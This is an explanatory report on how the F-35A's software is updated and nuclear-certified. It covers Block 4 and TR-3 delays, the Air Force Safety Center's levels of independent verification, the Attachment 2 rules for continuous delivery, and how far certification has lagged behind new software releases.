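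The same aircraft may also run different software at different times. The Department of the Air Force instruction allows a conventional-only release, in which a unit receives a new item before its nuclear certification because non-nuclear missions need it. The software manual's rule that only certified configurations may be used operationally seems to forbid this when read alone, but the rule refers to the instruction, which restricts uncertified items only in nuclear operations.

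An F-35A with a newer, uncertified operational flight program could therefore fly conventional missions, but maintainers would presumably have to reload the certified version before the aircraft took part in nuclear operations. This is an inference from the general rules, because the F-35A's own restrictions are not public.

The Master Nuclear Certification List shows which versions units may use and any restrictions on them. The Nuclear Weapons Center updates the list on the last working day of each month, or sooner if operations require it. Nuclear units must review the changes at least monthly.

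### Which edition of the manual applies

The 2020 edition of the Department of the Air Force manual, with its August 2022 changes, was still on the service's publications website in July 2026. There is no public sign of a newer edition, though an unannounced one could exist.

The replacement manual the Safety Center had planned to finish by April 2025 was still in draft that June. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* that more than 80 experts from the Air Force, industry and other parts of government met for three days to rewrite the manual. They wanted to give program offices more flexibility in development and commanders better information for their decisions. Colonel Lazar, who had disputed the Inspector General's finding on the F-35A, told them his team wanted to help systems reach the field "without slowing you down".

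The public has seen almost none of the draft. A photograph by Catanach shows a software engineer presenting changes to a section numbered 4.3.1.2. Paragraph 4.3 of the current manual has no subdivisions, so the drafters may have reorganized the chapter on verification, but the number is not enough to determine what they changed in substance.

Other Air Force documents are not reliable evidence of whether the new edition of the software manual exists. The Department of the Air Force amended its certification instruction in March 2026, but the instruction's reference list still cites the manual's 2012 edition.

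The F-35A's verification team worked under the original 2020 text. The 2022 changes clarified the definition of nuclear-critical software, put more emphasis on the Safing Command, and added requirements for integrity checking and navigation validation. Some of the current rules may therefore not have applied to Block 30P06.041-US. A later F-35A version would normally have to meet the amended text, or its replacement once the Air Force publishes one. The manual allows developers of older programs to modify certified software under the standard they originally used if current development standards are not feasible.

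## How is the F-35's software updated, and how often?

Block 4, the F-35's current modernization programme, adds new weapons, radar improvements, collision avoidance and other functions, mostly through software. The F-35 Joint Program Office planned to deliver it in small releases about every six months, under a model called Continuous Capability Development and Delivery (C2D2), but the releases have come much more slowly. The latest version for the F-35's older computers first flew in December 2021 and was due to reach the fleet in March 2023, but it was still in testing in September 2025.

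### Software, mission data and computers

Lockheed Martin writes new releases of the operational flight program to add functions and correct faults in earlier versions. Each release needs a long series of laboratory and flight tests.

Mission data files can change much faster than the operational flight program. They describe the radars, missile systems and aircraft that an F-35 may meet in a particular region, so that its sensors can identify them. Military reprogramming laboratories compile the files and can revise one when an adversary changes a radar, without waiting for a new flight program. Nuclear certification can also cover data files, so making these files separately does not automatically exempt them.

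The computers change slowest. Most F-35s still have a set called Technology Refresh 2 (TR-2). Its successor, TR-3, has new main mission computers, a new memory system and a new cockpit display. New aircraft leave the factory with TR-3, but a depot has to replace the equipment in older ones. A US Navy depot in North Carolina finished converting its first F-35Bs only in mid-2026 (Satam, 2026, *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades*). That June, fewer than 30% of Britain's F-35Bs had the configuration that Block 4 needs (Thomas, 2026, *Snapshot*).

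Lockheed Martin therefore maintains two lines of software, a 30 series for TR-2 and a 40 series for TR-3. In 30R08.03, for example, "30" is the series, "08" is the release and ".03" is the iteration, one of the successive attempts at that release.

### The six-month plan

C2D2 was a reaction to delays in the F-35's development. The original development programme ended in March 2024, more than a decade late, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress. Small, regular releases were meant to bring useful functions to pilots sooner, since a function that was not ready could wait for the next release without delaying the rest.

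By the early 2020s, the programme had moved away from the six-month interval and planned closer to one release a year. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, judges whether new equipment works in realistic combat conditions. Its *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers the year to September 2025, lists planned fielding dates of April 2021, May 2022 and March 2023 for three successive releases, leaving gaps of 13 and 10 months.

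### From code to the fleet

A release normally goes through these steps:

1. Lockheed Martin writes the code, combines it with the rest of the aircraft's software and tests the result in laboratories.
2. Developmental test pilots fly it to see whether it works as designed. When they find faults, the company produces another iteration and the pilots fly again.
3. Operational testers from the United States, Britain and Australia try early iterations in small, tightly controlled trials and in large joint exercises.
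4. The same team carries out dedicated operational testing, usually with the version that units will receive. It flies full missions against varying numbers of enemy aircraft and ground defences, and tests weapons. It can also fly missions in the Joint Simulation Environment, a set of linked F-35 cockpit simulators.
5. The programme office releases the software, and units load it onto their aircraft.

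Developmental and operational testing overlap. Most developmental test aircraft now have TR-3 computers, so operational testers fly early versions of the TR-2 software, which DOT&E describes as largely an extension of development. This helps Lockheed Martin find faults, but it uses flying time that the testers could otherwise spend evaluating finished software.

### How three releases turned out

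DOT&E compared the plans for the last three TR-2 releases with what happened:

| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Iterations needed | 7 | 8 | At least 13 |
| First developmental test flight | August 2020 | April 2021 | December 2021 |
| Planned release | April 2021 | May 2022 | March 2023 |
| Actual release | September 2021 | May 2022 | Still pending in September 2025 |
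| All planned capabilities? | Yes | No | No |

30R06 was five months late but complete. 30R07 came out in the planned month, but it took more than twice the planned number of iterations and was missing some of its capabilities. 30R08 was late and incomplete.

In February 2024, the operational testers stopped work on 30R08 because of critical faults and poor stability. They resumed limited work in October 2024 and began dedicated testing only in September 2025. In the year ending that month, they filed 17 reports of deficiencies in the software's capabilities, six of them in the most severe category.

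The number of reports is a poor measure of quality, because testers fly immature software partly to find faults. It is more worrying that many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. Regression testing means selectively retesting software after a change to check that what worked before still works.

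The version checked for the nuclear mission, Block 30P06.041-US, probably comes from the first of these releases. Its number matches 30R06.041, the sixth of that release's seven iterations, though no public document explains the difference between "P" and "R". If they are the same version, the checked software was older than 30R07, which had been out for 17 months when the F-35A completed its nuclear certification in October 2023.

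### Too few aircraft and simulators

Test capacity has been a bottleneck throughout. Operational testers need eight fully equipped F-35s for most missions, but some aircraft are always unavailable, so the programme has to plan and pay for about twelve. DOT&E expects a shortage because funding and contract delays have held up the necessary modifications and instruments.

Simulation could relieve some of the pressure, but it also lags behind the aircraft. Engineers have to build a simulated F-35 to match each release, then show that it behaves enough like the real one for testers to rely on its results. For 30R08, the programme expected to finish this work no earlier than late 2026, more than three years after the release should have reached the fleet. Under the initial Block 4 contract, it had funded only two more versions of the simulated aircraft, the one due in 2026 and one after that.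 DOT&E called this unacceptable and recommended funding a version for every release.

The programme also completed only three of the nine cybersecurity tests scheduled for the year to September 2025, mainly because the specialist team had lost many of its staff. Testers have worked on permanently grounded aircraft that developers also need, so they cannot run the more disruptive tests. The programme office had set aside a retired test aircraft for cybersecurity testing, but its transfer was late.

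### The TR-3 delivery halt

TR-3 was due in April 2023, according to Defense One (2025). By July 2023 it still did not work well enough, and the government stopped accepting new F-35s built with it. Gizmodo's *The F-35 Program Can't Seem to Pull Off a Needed Software Update* quotes a programme spokesman as saying that TR-3 had to at least match TR-2 before the government would accept it for operational use. Lockheed Martin kept building aircraft and parked dozens of them, mostly in Fort Worth, Texas.

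Hardware caused some of the delay. The main processor's design was immature, so the supplier delivered too few units, late and with defects. New sensors that give the pilot a view all around the aircraft were also behind schedule. The software also had serious problems. Test pilots described faults in the radar and cockpit displays, and GAO reports that TR-3 did not reliably start up.

Deliveries restarted in July 2024 with a reduced version of the software. Developers had switched off some combat functions that TR-2 aircraft already had, which made the rest more stable. The first two aircraft delivered were F-35As, one for Alabama and one for Nevada. In Lockheed Martin's *F-35 TR-3 Deliveries Begin*, Lieutenant General Mike Schmidt, then the programme's chief, set out a phased plan in which the first aircraft would be suitable for basic training, those delivered from the end of August would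 be suitable for combat training, and full combat capability would follow in 2025.

By mid-September the government had accepted 36 of the upgraded jets (Losey, 2024, *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*). Lockheed Martin cleared the backlog in May 2025 (Navy Times, *Lockheed delivered record 191 F-35s as it cleared out TR-3 backlog*). Programme officials told GAO that leaving more than 100 aircraft at the company's facilities would have been too risky. The services could train pilots on the delivered jets but could not use them in combat.

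The Pentagon held back about $5 million for each of these aircraft, to release in stages as Lockheed Martin met conditions such as showing that the weapons worked. In January 2025 it reduced the withheld amount by $1.2 million per aircraft, according to Army Recognition's *US armed forces receive 72 F-35 fighters upgraded with TR3 digital power*, and planned to pay out the rest through 2026.

Other payments weakened this pressure. The TR-3 delays would have cost Lockheed Martin most of its bonus for on-time delivery on three production lots, but the programme changed the contract to let the company earn part of the money in other ways. More than $100 million went towards extra capacity in its software laboratories, and a separate $100 million or more went towards TR-3 repairs, sensors and test equipment. GAO criticized the programme for giving the company a second chance at fees it would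 otherwise have lost. The laboratories did need more capacity, but Lockheed Martin was responsible for much of the delay and received bonus money to help fix it.

### Is TR-3 finished?

Lockheed Martin and the test office give very different answers about whether the TR-3 upgrade is finished. In June 2025 a Lockheed executive said the company believed the upgrade was ready to support combat, with one capability still awaiting government validation, according to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed believes it has finished F-35 TR-3 upgrade, executive says* (2025). Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Breaks Delivery Record, Continues Combat Success in 2025* (2026) lists the completion of TR-3 among the company's achievements for the year.

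DOT&E, however, found that the US services had not yet received any combat-capable TR-3 aircraft. The programme office had judged the first two TR-3 releases, 40R01 and 40R02, unsuitable for operational testing, which will start with 40R03. The services had accepted aircraft for more than a year before any TR-3 software went through dedicated operational testing.

The two sides may disagree partly because they mean different things by "finished". Lockheed Martin could have delivered all the software it owed for TR-3 before the government had shown that the aircraft worked in combat. The test office has much stronger evidence on whether the jets are ready to fight, because it draws on independent testing, while Lockheed Martin stood to receive payments that had been withheld.

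The unfinished software affected the fleet's readiness. The share of time that F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Air Force officials attributed part of the 2025 drop to software delays that left new jets unable to perform their missions, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). They also blamed scarce parts and corrosion.

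Much of the public evidence on TR-3 is at least a year old. In 2025, programme officials expected deliveries of combat-capable TR-3 aircraft to begin in 2026. GAO's next annual review of the modernization, dated 25 June 2026, would have been the obvious place to check for an update, but the Pentagon blocked its release by marking it as controlled unclassified information, the same label it used for the redactions in the Inspector General's evaluation. *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that the congressional defence committees received the review but the public can see only its title. *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026) reports that the review was still unpublished in September, when a British minister confirmed that the Ministry of Defence had not seen it.

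### A smaller Block 4

The programme originally planned to deliver 66 Block 4 capabilities by 2026. It later moved the date to 2029, and then to 2031 at the earliest for a shorter list. The estimated cost rose from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion, but the higher figure dates from 2021 and covers the older, larger plan. When GAO finished its 2025 review, the programme had not yet estimated the cost of the reduced plan.

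A review team commissioned by the Department of Defense concluded in 2024 that many Block 4 capabilities would not reach the fleet until the mid-2030s. Officials therefore decided to keep only those they could deliver by 2031 without an upgraded engine. New electronics need more power and cooling than the current engine can comfortably provide. The other capabilities would move to later programmes or be dropped. Officials admitted that the result would not meet the intent of the original Block 4.

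The programme's present chief, Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, gave newer figures to a Senate subcommittee on 23 June 2026. His written testimony, *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello* (2026), gives the number of Block 4 capabilities as 55. The hearing transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program* (2026), records him saying that 22 were in the fleet and six more were due that summer. If the 22 and the 55 refer to the same list, the programme had delivered 40% of it after about eight years.

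Masiello's list may not be the reduced one that officials described to GAO. He said the engine and cooling upgrades were essential for the full capabilities of Block 4, but the reduced plan was supposed to leave out anything that depended on those upgrades.

Masiello also told the senators that the previous year's software upgrade delivered seven capabilities, but DOT&E had found that no new combat capability reached the fleet in fiscal year 2025. Both could be right if the upgrade came out between October and December 2025, after the fiscal year ended, or if the programme counts capabilities that DOT&E would not consider ready for combat.

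### Would faster releases help?

The programme has good reason to want frequent releases, because potential enemies have built better air defences and electronic weapons since the F-35's original requirements were set in 2000. New mission data can help an F-35 recognize a new radar, but adding a weapon or a new method of jamming requires a new operational flight program, and sometimes new hardware.

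Delay also leaves known faults in the fleet. Testers found more cyber weaknesses in the F-35 and its support systems in fiscal year 2025, even though they completed only a third of the planned tests. Pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight, which DOT&E warns could have severe consequences in combat. Engineers may correct such problems within weeks, but pilots don't benefit until their aircraft receive the correction. When releases are further apart, each one also contains more changes, which makes it harder for testers to tell which change caused a fault.

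Frequent releases are useful only if testing keeps up. Each new version can break functions that used to work, as 30R08 did, so testers have to repeat old tests as well as run new ones. Masiello conceded that for years "software complexity outpaced available integration and test capacity." His account largely matches the test office's criticism.

GAO recommends wider use of short cycles of design, testing and production, rather than slower releases, with digital models that let developers find problems in simulation before they build anything. The F-35's record is also weak evidence against frequent releases in general, because the programme never managed to make them. It planned a rapid schedule without enough laboratories, test aircraft and simulators to support it.

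Masiello's remedy is to expand that capacity and switch from event-driven to time-based releases. An event-driven release goes out when its contents are ready, while a time-based release goes out on a set date with whatever is ready by then. The two most recent TR-2 releases illustrate the difference, whether or not their managers intended to follow these approaches. 30R07 met its date but lost some of its contents, while 30R08 missed its date by years.

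Fixed dates would help units plan their training and maintenance, and if a fix missed one release, they would know when to expect it. Managers could also be tempted to cut testing short to meet a deadline. Masiello did not specify in his written testimony the interval between releases or how much additional test capacity the programme would have. If capacity stays at its 2025 level, the programme can meet fixed dates only by putting less into each release or testing it less.

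## Which updates need a new nuclear certification?

Whether a software update needs a new nuclear certification depends mainly on how the changed component can affect a Critical Signal, an action or message that helps ready the weapon or make it safe. The size of the change matters much less, so correcting one line of code can require the strictest check in the Air Force's manual, while redesigning a weather display may require none. The Air Force Safety Center decides how much checking the software needs, but only for changes that the program office reports.

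### The impact statement

The program office submits a Nuclear Certification Impact Statement to report a proposed change. Under the Department of the Air Force certification instruction, the program manager should consider effects well beyond the code. For example, a new cockpit procedure may require revised technical manuals, more training or another inspection of the unit.

The Department of the Air Force manual also requires an analysis of Critical Signals when a software change involves a component on a signal's path, or one that exchanges data with such a component. The analysis should be detailed enough to show which signals the update could affect.

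The statement then goes through these steps:

1. The certification team at the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center circulates it to the Safety Center, the command that flies the aircraft and the Nuclear Weapons Center's own specialists.
2. Each of them decides what evidence it needs, if any.
3. If nobody needs any, the team sends the program manager a "No Impact" letter. The letter may still ask for an administrative step, such as updating the Master Nuclear Certification List.
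4. If somebody does, the team draws up a basic list of tasks, which the program office turns into a full certification plan. Work begins once the reviewers have signed the plan and the team has approved it.

When a change affects certification, each plan covers only what that change requires, so the program office does not have to repeat the whole certification. A software correction might need a new safety letter and an amended manual, but no new safety rules or test drops.

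The main weakness is the first step, in which the program manager and the command that flies the aircraft judge whether a change could affect certification at all. Both have reasons to want the release soon, and if they wrongly conclude that a change could not affect certification, the Safety Center may never see it. The instruction is also unclear about how much discretion they have. One paragraph requires a certified item to restart the process after any change that alters its certification status, which someone must first judge. Another requires a restart whenever the item needs modification, without that condition.

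The office must file at least 45 days before it asks companies for bids or reaches an equivalent milestone, but the instruction sets no deadline for the reviewers to respond. With a release every six months, the office might have to file before developers have decided what the release will contain.

An update can also subject an aircraft to newer rules. The Department of the Air Force's design manual for nuclear weapon systems (2023) does not require changes to an aircraft already in service just because the safety criteria have become stricter. But a modified aircraft must meet the current criteria where they apply, unless the program office obtains a deviation. This gives program offices a reason to leave nuclear components alone, even when a change would improve them.

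### Three levels of checking

The Safety Center chooses among three levels of checking for software:

| | Cross-check analysis | Safety analysis and evaluation | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show that the software does what the safety rules require and nothing harmful besides, whether by accident or sabotage | Show that the software does what the safety rules require | Show that a change elsewhere has not disturbed Critical Signals |
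| Typical trigger | The component starts, affects or validates a Critical Signal, or shares memory with one that affects it | The component carries target data, supplies navigation data, passes on Critical Signals or tests parts of the weapon system | The component is outside the nuclear code but might interact with it |
| Who does it | An independent team | An independent team | The developer, or an organization the program office picks |
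| Tests | The team writes its own tests for sabotage and unintended actions | The team may reuse the developer's tests | The developer's existing tests |
| Output | A verification report, sent directly to the Safety Center | A verification report, sent directly to the Safety Center | Test results in the program office's safety submission |

For the two independent checks, the Safety Center also approves a verification plan before the team carries it out. The team may deliver its report in stages so the Safety Center can start reading before the work is complete.

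Department of the Air Force rules are meant to keep the developer from learning how the independent team tests, since a developer who knew could write software just to pass those tests. Team members sign nondisclosure agreements. After leaving, they may not join the developer's team on the same program for three years or the length of the latest release cycle, whichever is longer. The team's fault reports should not reveal which test found the fault. If a fault looks like deliberate sabotage, the team must report it directly to the Safety Center.

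Regression testing lacks this separation. It is appropriate only if developers have not changed the nuclear code and the Safety Center has independently judged that the update is unlikely to affect nuclear functions. The developer then runs every existing qualification test that checks whether Critical Signals work only with authorization, whether the Safing Command always works, or whether the changed software still exchanges data correctly with the nuclear software. The tests should focus on the connections between the changed software and the nuclear software, because a test of the whole aircraft could miss a small fault in one of them.

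Regression testing may still be a burden for a programme that is short of test equipment. The developer must run the final tests on hardware equivalent to the production version. The manual also allows emulators and simulators for the independent checks if the team can show they are equivalent, but this option does not appear in the rule on regression testing.

Different components of one release may need different levels. The triggers for these levels also overlap. Software written specially for the weapon system needs safety analysis and evaluation if it passes on Critical Signals. But an update to a component that passes on a protected signal and cannot interpret it may qualify for regression testing. The manual does not specify which rule takes precedence, so the Safety Center has to decide.

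### Five updates

The examples below are invented, and the Safety Center could decide differently in a real case.

#### A display in its own partition

A partition is an area of memory that the operating system closes to other programs. If developers change the colours of a weather display that runs in its own partition and sends nothing to nuclear-critical software, the most likely result is a No Impact letter. If the change forces developers to rebuild other software that interacts with nuclear-critical software, the Safety Center would probably ask for regression testing.

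A display that shows the weapon's status is more sensitive. The manual requires a dedicated screen for it, or a fixed area of a larger one. It also forbids a nuclear label next to a button that cannot start a function, since a pilot might think a command had gone through. If the pilot gives nuclear commands through the display, its software may initiate Critical Signals and would then need a cross-check analysis. The weather display's software would need one too if it shared a partition with software that affects a Critical Signal.

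#### Code that handles consent to prearm

Suppose a software component reacts too slowly when a pilot withdraws consent to prearm, and developers can fix this by changing one line. The fix needs a cross-check analysis because the component affects a Critical Signal. The manual doesn't exempt small changes or changes that make the aircraft safer.

Besides the usual steps of a cross-check analysis, the independent team would have to examine timing closely, because the software must meet its deadline for cancelling a signal even when the processor is most heavily loaded.

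Because a full check is needed, a program office with several small faults to fix has good reason to combine the fixes in one release. Nuclear units keep flying the version with the known faults until the check is complete.

#### The same source code on a new processor or compiler

Source code can behave differently after a move to a new compiler or processor, even if nobody edits it. A new compiler may arrange the instructions or memory differently, and a new processor changes how long each operation takes. A component that would normally need a cross-check analysis, safety analysis or evaluation therefore needs a new one after the move. The team should focus on the effects of the move.

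Regression testing is enough if developers rebuild nuclear-critical software with the same tools and for the same processor, perhaps because another part of the release has changed. Developers should provide evidence that the rebuilt software is identical to the certified version, for example by comparing the intermediate steps of the two builds.

The F-35's switch from Technology Refresh 2 to Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) computers looks like a large example of the first kind of change. If nuclear-critical components run on the main mission computers that TR-3 replaces, they would need a new cross-check analysis even if Lockheed Martin left their code unchanged.

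#### Software that merges navigation sources

A component that supplies navigation data normally needs safety analysis and evaluation. The manual waives this if the aircraft combines at least two independent sources that use different physical effects. Its example is a radar combined with an inertial system, which works out position from the aircraft's movements. A fault in one is unlikely to produce the same wrong position as a fault in the other.

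That relief does not apply to the software that combines them, which would most likely need a cross-check analysis because its output affects navigation validation. An update that only gave the radar more influence in certain conditions would probably need one too.

The waiver thus makes it easier to change the sensors, but the software that merges their data still gets the strictest check. This suits an aircraft whose sensors change often while the merging method stays the same. It helps much less if developers keep improving that method.

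#### Mission-planning software

The exemption for mission-planning software ends when the crew enters the target data into the weapon system. Any component that carries the data inside the aircraft needs safety analysis and evaluation. If a new planning tool produced files in a different format, the tool would stay exempt, but the aircraft software that reads the files would have to change and be checked.

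The exemption makes most sense if the crew checks the target data on entry. A pilot who types in coordinates has a much better chance of noticing a mistake than one who loads a long file prepared by someone else, though the manual treats both as human intent.

### Attachment 2 and continuous delivery

Under the rules described so far, even an update to a weather display may have to wait for a decision on its impact statement. Attachment 2 of the software manual, which the Department of the Air Force added in August 2022, offers a way to avoid this wait for some software.

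The manual bans program offices from using continuous delivery to send nuclear-critical software to operational units. It says the developer's tests, automated tests and any extra checks the program office wants are not enough, because nobody outside the program would have examined the software. It notes that civil aviation authorities and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also expect independent checks of safety-critical software.

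The ban applies only to delivering software, so developers may write it however they like. They may use Agile methods, which build software in short cycles, and may produce a new version every day for their own use.

The limits of the ban are less clear. One paragraph extends it to all software that needs either of the two independent checks, which would include some components that are not necessarily nuclear-critical, such as a single navigation sensor. But the same paragraph then permits continuous delivery for software that is not nuclear-critical. A cautious program office would follow the stricter wording.

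The rules also differ from the Pentagon's general approach to software. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War (formerly Department of Defense) instruction that took effect in September, promotes reusing software to deliver capabilities faster. Its statement of purpose does not mention nuclear weapons.

#### How a program office qualifies

To use continuous delivery for the rest of the software, a program office has to do the following:

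1. **Certify the first release.** It goes through the normal process, starting with an impact statement.
2. **Separate the software.** Components that can affect Critical Signals run on their own processors, or in partitions that the operating system enforces.
3. **Make data flow one way.** Nuclear-critical software may send status information to the frequently updated software, but must not receive data or commands from it. It sends the information automatically and never in answer to a request, because a request would itself be an input.
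4. **Use a one-way connection.** The manual specifically excludes moderated buses, presumably meaning shared data links on which a controller tells each device when to transmit.
5. **Encrypt Critical Signals** that leave the nuclear-critical software's control, and make sure no outside software can decrypt them.
6. **Get independent reviews.** The verification team reviews the aircraft's design, the release process and the method of regression testing. It must confirm that a release cannot change the nuclear-critical software or put unknown code into its memory.
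7. **Automate regression testing** and run it on every release. The tests concentrate on connections between the two kinds of software and on hardware they share, such as network controllers.

If the Safety Center and the verification team agree that the design meets these conditions, the Safety Center should allow regular updates to the non-critical software without certifying each one. The verification team does not have to review every later change to the tests. Any change to the nuclear-critical software still goes through the normal process.

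Under the manual, a program office should not cut regression tests to meet a release date, but should spend more to run them faster. This requirement would matter for the F-35, whose testers found that new releases often broke functions that had worked before.

#### When small changes add up

Approval under Attachment 2 is not permanent. The Safety Center may require another independent check of unchanged nuclear-critical software because changes to the surrounding software have accumulated. Outside Attachment 2, it can also require regression testing when several changes to uncertified components, perhaps spread over many releases, could together affect a Critical Signal.

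For example, suppose a network controller carries both the Safing Command and ordinary data, and ordinary data uses 65% of its capacity. Ten updates each add three percentage points. After each update, an automated test confirms that the Safing Command still arrives, and the release looks almost the same as the one before. After the tenth, ordinary data uses 95% of the capacity, and a burst of traffic in an emergency could delay the command.

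Testers would miss this if they compared each release only with its predecessor, so they would also need to compare it with the release that the independent team examined.

The manual sets no limit on the number of changes or the time between checks. This lets the Safety Center respond to the actual risk, but makes it hard for a program office to plan. Although the manual does not require it, the two could agree in advance on measurable limits, such as the share of network capacity that ordinary data may use.

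### Could the F-35 qualify?

Separation is probably the easiest condition for a modern fighter to meet. The manual already requires real-time operating systems in nuclear software to follow ARINC 653, an avionics standard that separates programs in memory and processing time, or to provide equivalent memory separation. Several functions could therefore share a computer without being able to overwrite one another's data.

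One-way data flow is much harder. Nuclear-critical software needs data on the pilot's commands, the locations of the aircraft and target, and whether the weapon is ready. Attachment 2 does not forbid these inputs, but they must not come from software that the programme updates continuously. In practice, the aircraft would have three groups of software: nuclear-critical software, supporting software that supplies its inputs and also changes slowly, and software that developers can update freely. The third group gets smaller as the nuclear functions need more inputs.

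Sensor fusion, which combines data from the radar, cameras and other sensors into a single picture, adds to the difficulty because an update to one sensor can affect everything that uses the picture. Developers could still update the fusion software often if the picture goes only to the pilot's displays, but not if nuclear-critical software takes the aircraft's position from it.

Putting a slowly changing component between the continuously delivered software and the nuclear-critical part would not solve the problem, because the verification team has to ensure that the software cannot affect that part, even indirectly. Engineers could instead give the nuclear functions their own navigation path, with a small, stable component to merge two sources, and keep the fused picture for everything else.

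The cockpit display raises a similar problem. Software that only shows the weapon's status could sit in the frequently updated part, because it receives data and sends none back, but software that reads a pilot's nuclear commands could not. Engineers would have to separate the two functions cleanly on a large shared screen.

Encryption prevents a network component that cannot decrypt a Critical Signal from forging a valid one, but the component may still delay or lose the signal. A lost Safing Command could leave the weapon prearmed, so engineers would need a backup, such as the keep-alive device, or would have to treat the network software as nuclear-critical too.

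A fighter could therefore meet the conditions if its designers had planned for them. The published rules do not show how the F-35's software divides memory, which computers run the nuclear-critical components, or whether those components use fused data.

The Safety Center issued the F-35A's safety letter twenty days before Attachment 2 was published, so the aircraft's original approval cannot have relied on the published version. The Safety Center could have approved the F-35A under Attachment 2 since then. But neither the manual nor the certification instruction names any approved aircraft, and the Department of Defense Inspector General evaluated only the September 2022 design certification. None of these documents shows that the F-35A may receive frequent updates under Attachment 2.

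### Is separation worth the cost?

Separating nuclear-critical software from the rest is expensive at the start, because engineers may have to add processors, install one-way connections and build a second navigation path. Moving the software into a new partition or onto a new processor would itself require an independent check. Without separation, later costs are higher because an independent team with access to Lockheed Martin's code and laboratories has to check more of each release.

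A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates what the choice depends on. Suppose one full independent check costs 1, separation costs 5 including its first certification, and automated regression testing costs 0.1 per release. Without separation, every release that goes to nuclear units needs a full check, whereas with it only one in four does, either because it changes nuclear-critical software or because earlier changes have accumulated.

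| Approach | Cost at the start | Average cost per release | Releases that nuclear units can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separation, check every release | 0 | 1.00 | All |
| No separation, check one release in four | 0 | 0.25 | One in four |
| Separation | 5 | 0.35 | All |

Compared with checking every release, separation saves 0.65 per release and pays for itself after eight releases. That would take four years at the F-35's original pace of a release every six months, or eight years at one a year, so slower releases weaken the financial case.

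Separation costs more at the start than checking only one release in four, and slightly more per release. The extra money would give nuclear units newer software, since they could otherwise use only every fourth release for the nuclear mission. How much this is worth depends on what the skipped releases contain. A better way to recognize enemy radars could help a crew survive a nuclear mission, but a new conventional missile would not.

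Repeated checks give an independent team more chances to find an old mistake, but a team that has to hurry from one release to the next may miss new ones. Separation depends heavily on a single judgement that the barrier is complete. If the team overlooks a connection, many later updates could reach nuclear units before anyone checks again. The Safety Center can reduce this risk by demanding a new check before something goes wrong.

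Separation is probably the better investment for a new aircraft that will receive frequent updates for decades, since designers can plan the computers and data links around it. The case is weaker for the F-35 because the whole fleet might have to carry the redesigned software, and possibly new hardware, even though only designated units have the nuclear role. Partial separation may be more realistic, starting with functions that don't need to send data to the nuclear part, such as identifying enemy radars.

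Separating the nuclear-critical software from the rest would be cheapest during a change of computers. Any nuclear-critical software that moves to TR-3 needs an independent check of the move anyway, and the same check could cover the new partitions. If the programme certifies TR-3 for the nuclear mission first and separates the software later, it will have to pay for a second check.

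## What has happened to the certified fleets as the software changed?

Engineers checked one F-35A software version, Block 30P06.041-US, for the nuclear mission, and the Air Force has since paid for years of work to certify later versions. The public evidence does not show that it has finished certifying any of them. When the F-35A completed its certification in October 2023, the fleet already had a newer software release, and Lockheed Martin was building new aircraft with different computers.

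Officials rarely disclose which version nuclear units load, so the evidence comes from budget documents, the titles of letters and a few press statements.

### How far certification lagged behind

The F-35A completed its certification 843 days after the verification team's final report, or almost 28 months:

| Stage | Days | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Verification report to safety letter | 394 (about 13 months) | 47% |
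| Safety letter to design approval | 71 | 8% |
| Design approval to operational certification | 378 | 45% |

The software was older than this when units could first use it, because Lockheed Martin had to write it before the team could check it. The calculation also assumes that the final approval covered the version the team checked, which the title of the approval letter does not confirm.

Under the original plan for a release every six months, four or five new versions would have come out in those 28 months. The later, slower plan scheduled two for the existing Technology Refresh 2 (TR-2) computers, 30R07 in May 2022 and 30R08 in March 2023, plus the first software for TR-3 in April 2023. Of these three, only 30R07 had reached the fleet by October 2023. If the checked version belongs to release 30R06, as its number suggests, it was only one release out of date at that point.

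The F-35's delays therefore hid much of the certification lag. If the programme starts to meet its release dates, the gap between the newest software and the certified software will widen unless certification also speeds up.

A second certification could well be faster. The dispute over the verification team's independence probably added to the first 394 days, and F-35A units were learning the nuclear mission from scratch. F-15E units, which already had a nuclear role, completed the operational half in 103 days. Using that figure instead of the F-35A's 378 days gives a total of 568 days, or about 19 months. If a software change required no new operational certification, the total would be 465 days, or about 15 months. In either case, a programme that releases software every six months would issue at least two more versions before nuclear units could use the one under review. These estimates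 are rough, since a small update might need much less checking and a change of computers might need more.

### Recertification in the budget

Well before it had certified the first version, the Air Force planned to certify later ones. The Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), part of its budget request to Congress, included money for "delta" nuclear certification. Engineers use "delta" to mean a difference, so the term presumably means certifying what has changed since an earlier approval.

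The request covered two such changes, one for aircraft from Lot 14, a production batch with additional hardware and software for the nuclear role, and one for Lot 15, the first batch with TR-3. The work was due to run from spring 2019 to September 2024, overlapping with the initial certification. Such overlap is a sensible way to shorten the lag, because engineers can prepare the next version while others review the last one.

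The delta work was also expensive. The U.S. Air Force budgeted $26.5 million over two years for Lockheed Martin's share, more than a third of the $71.9 million it budgeted for the company's main nuclear development work in the same period. The same budget included only $3.8 million for support from the Nuclear Weapons Center and the Safety Center, though both may have had other funds.

The Air Force may have included the Lot 14 work in the initial certification. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the title of the Safety Center's October 2021 objection included the words "F-35 Lot 14 Block 30p06.041", so the team apparently checked the version for Lot 14 aircraft. If so, TR-3 would be the main outstanding change.

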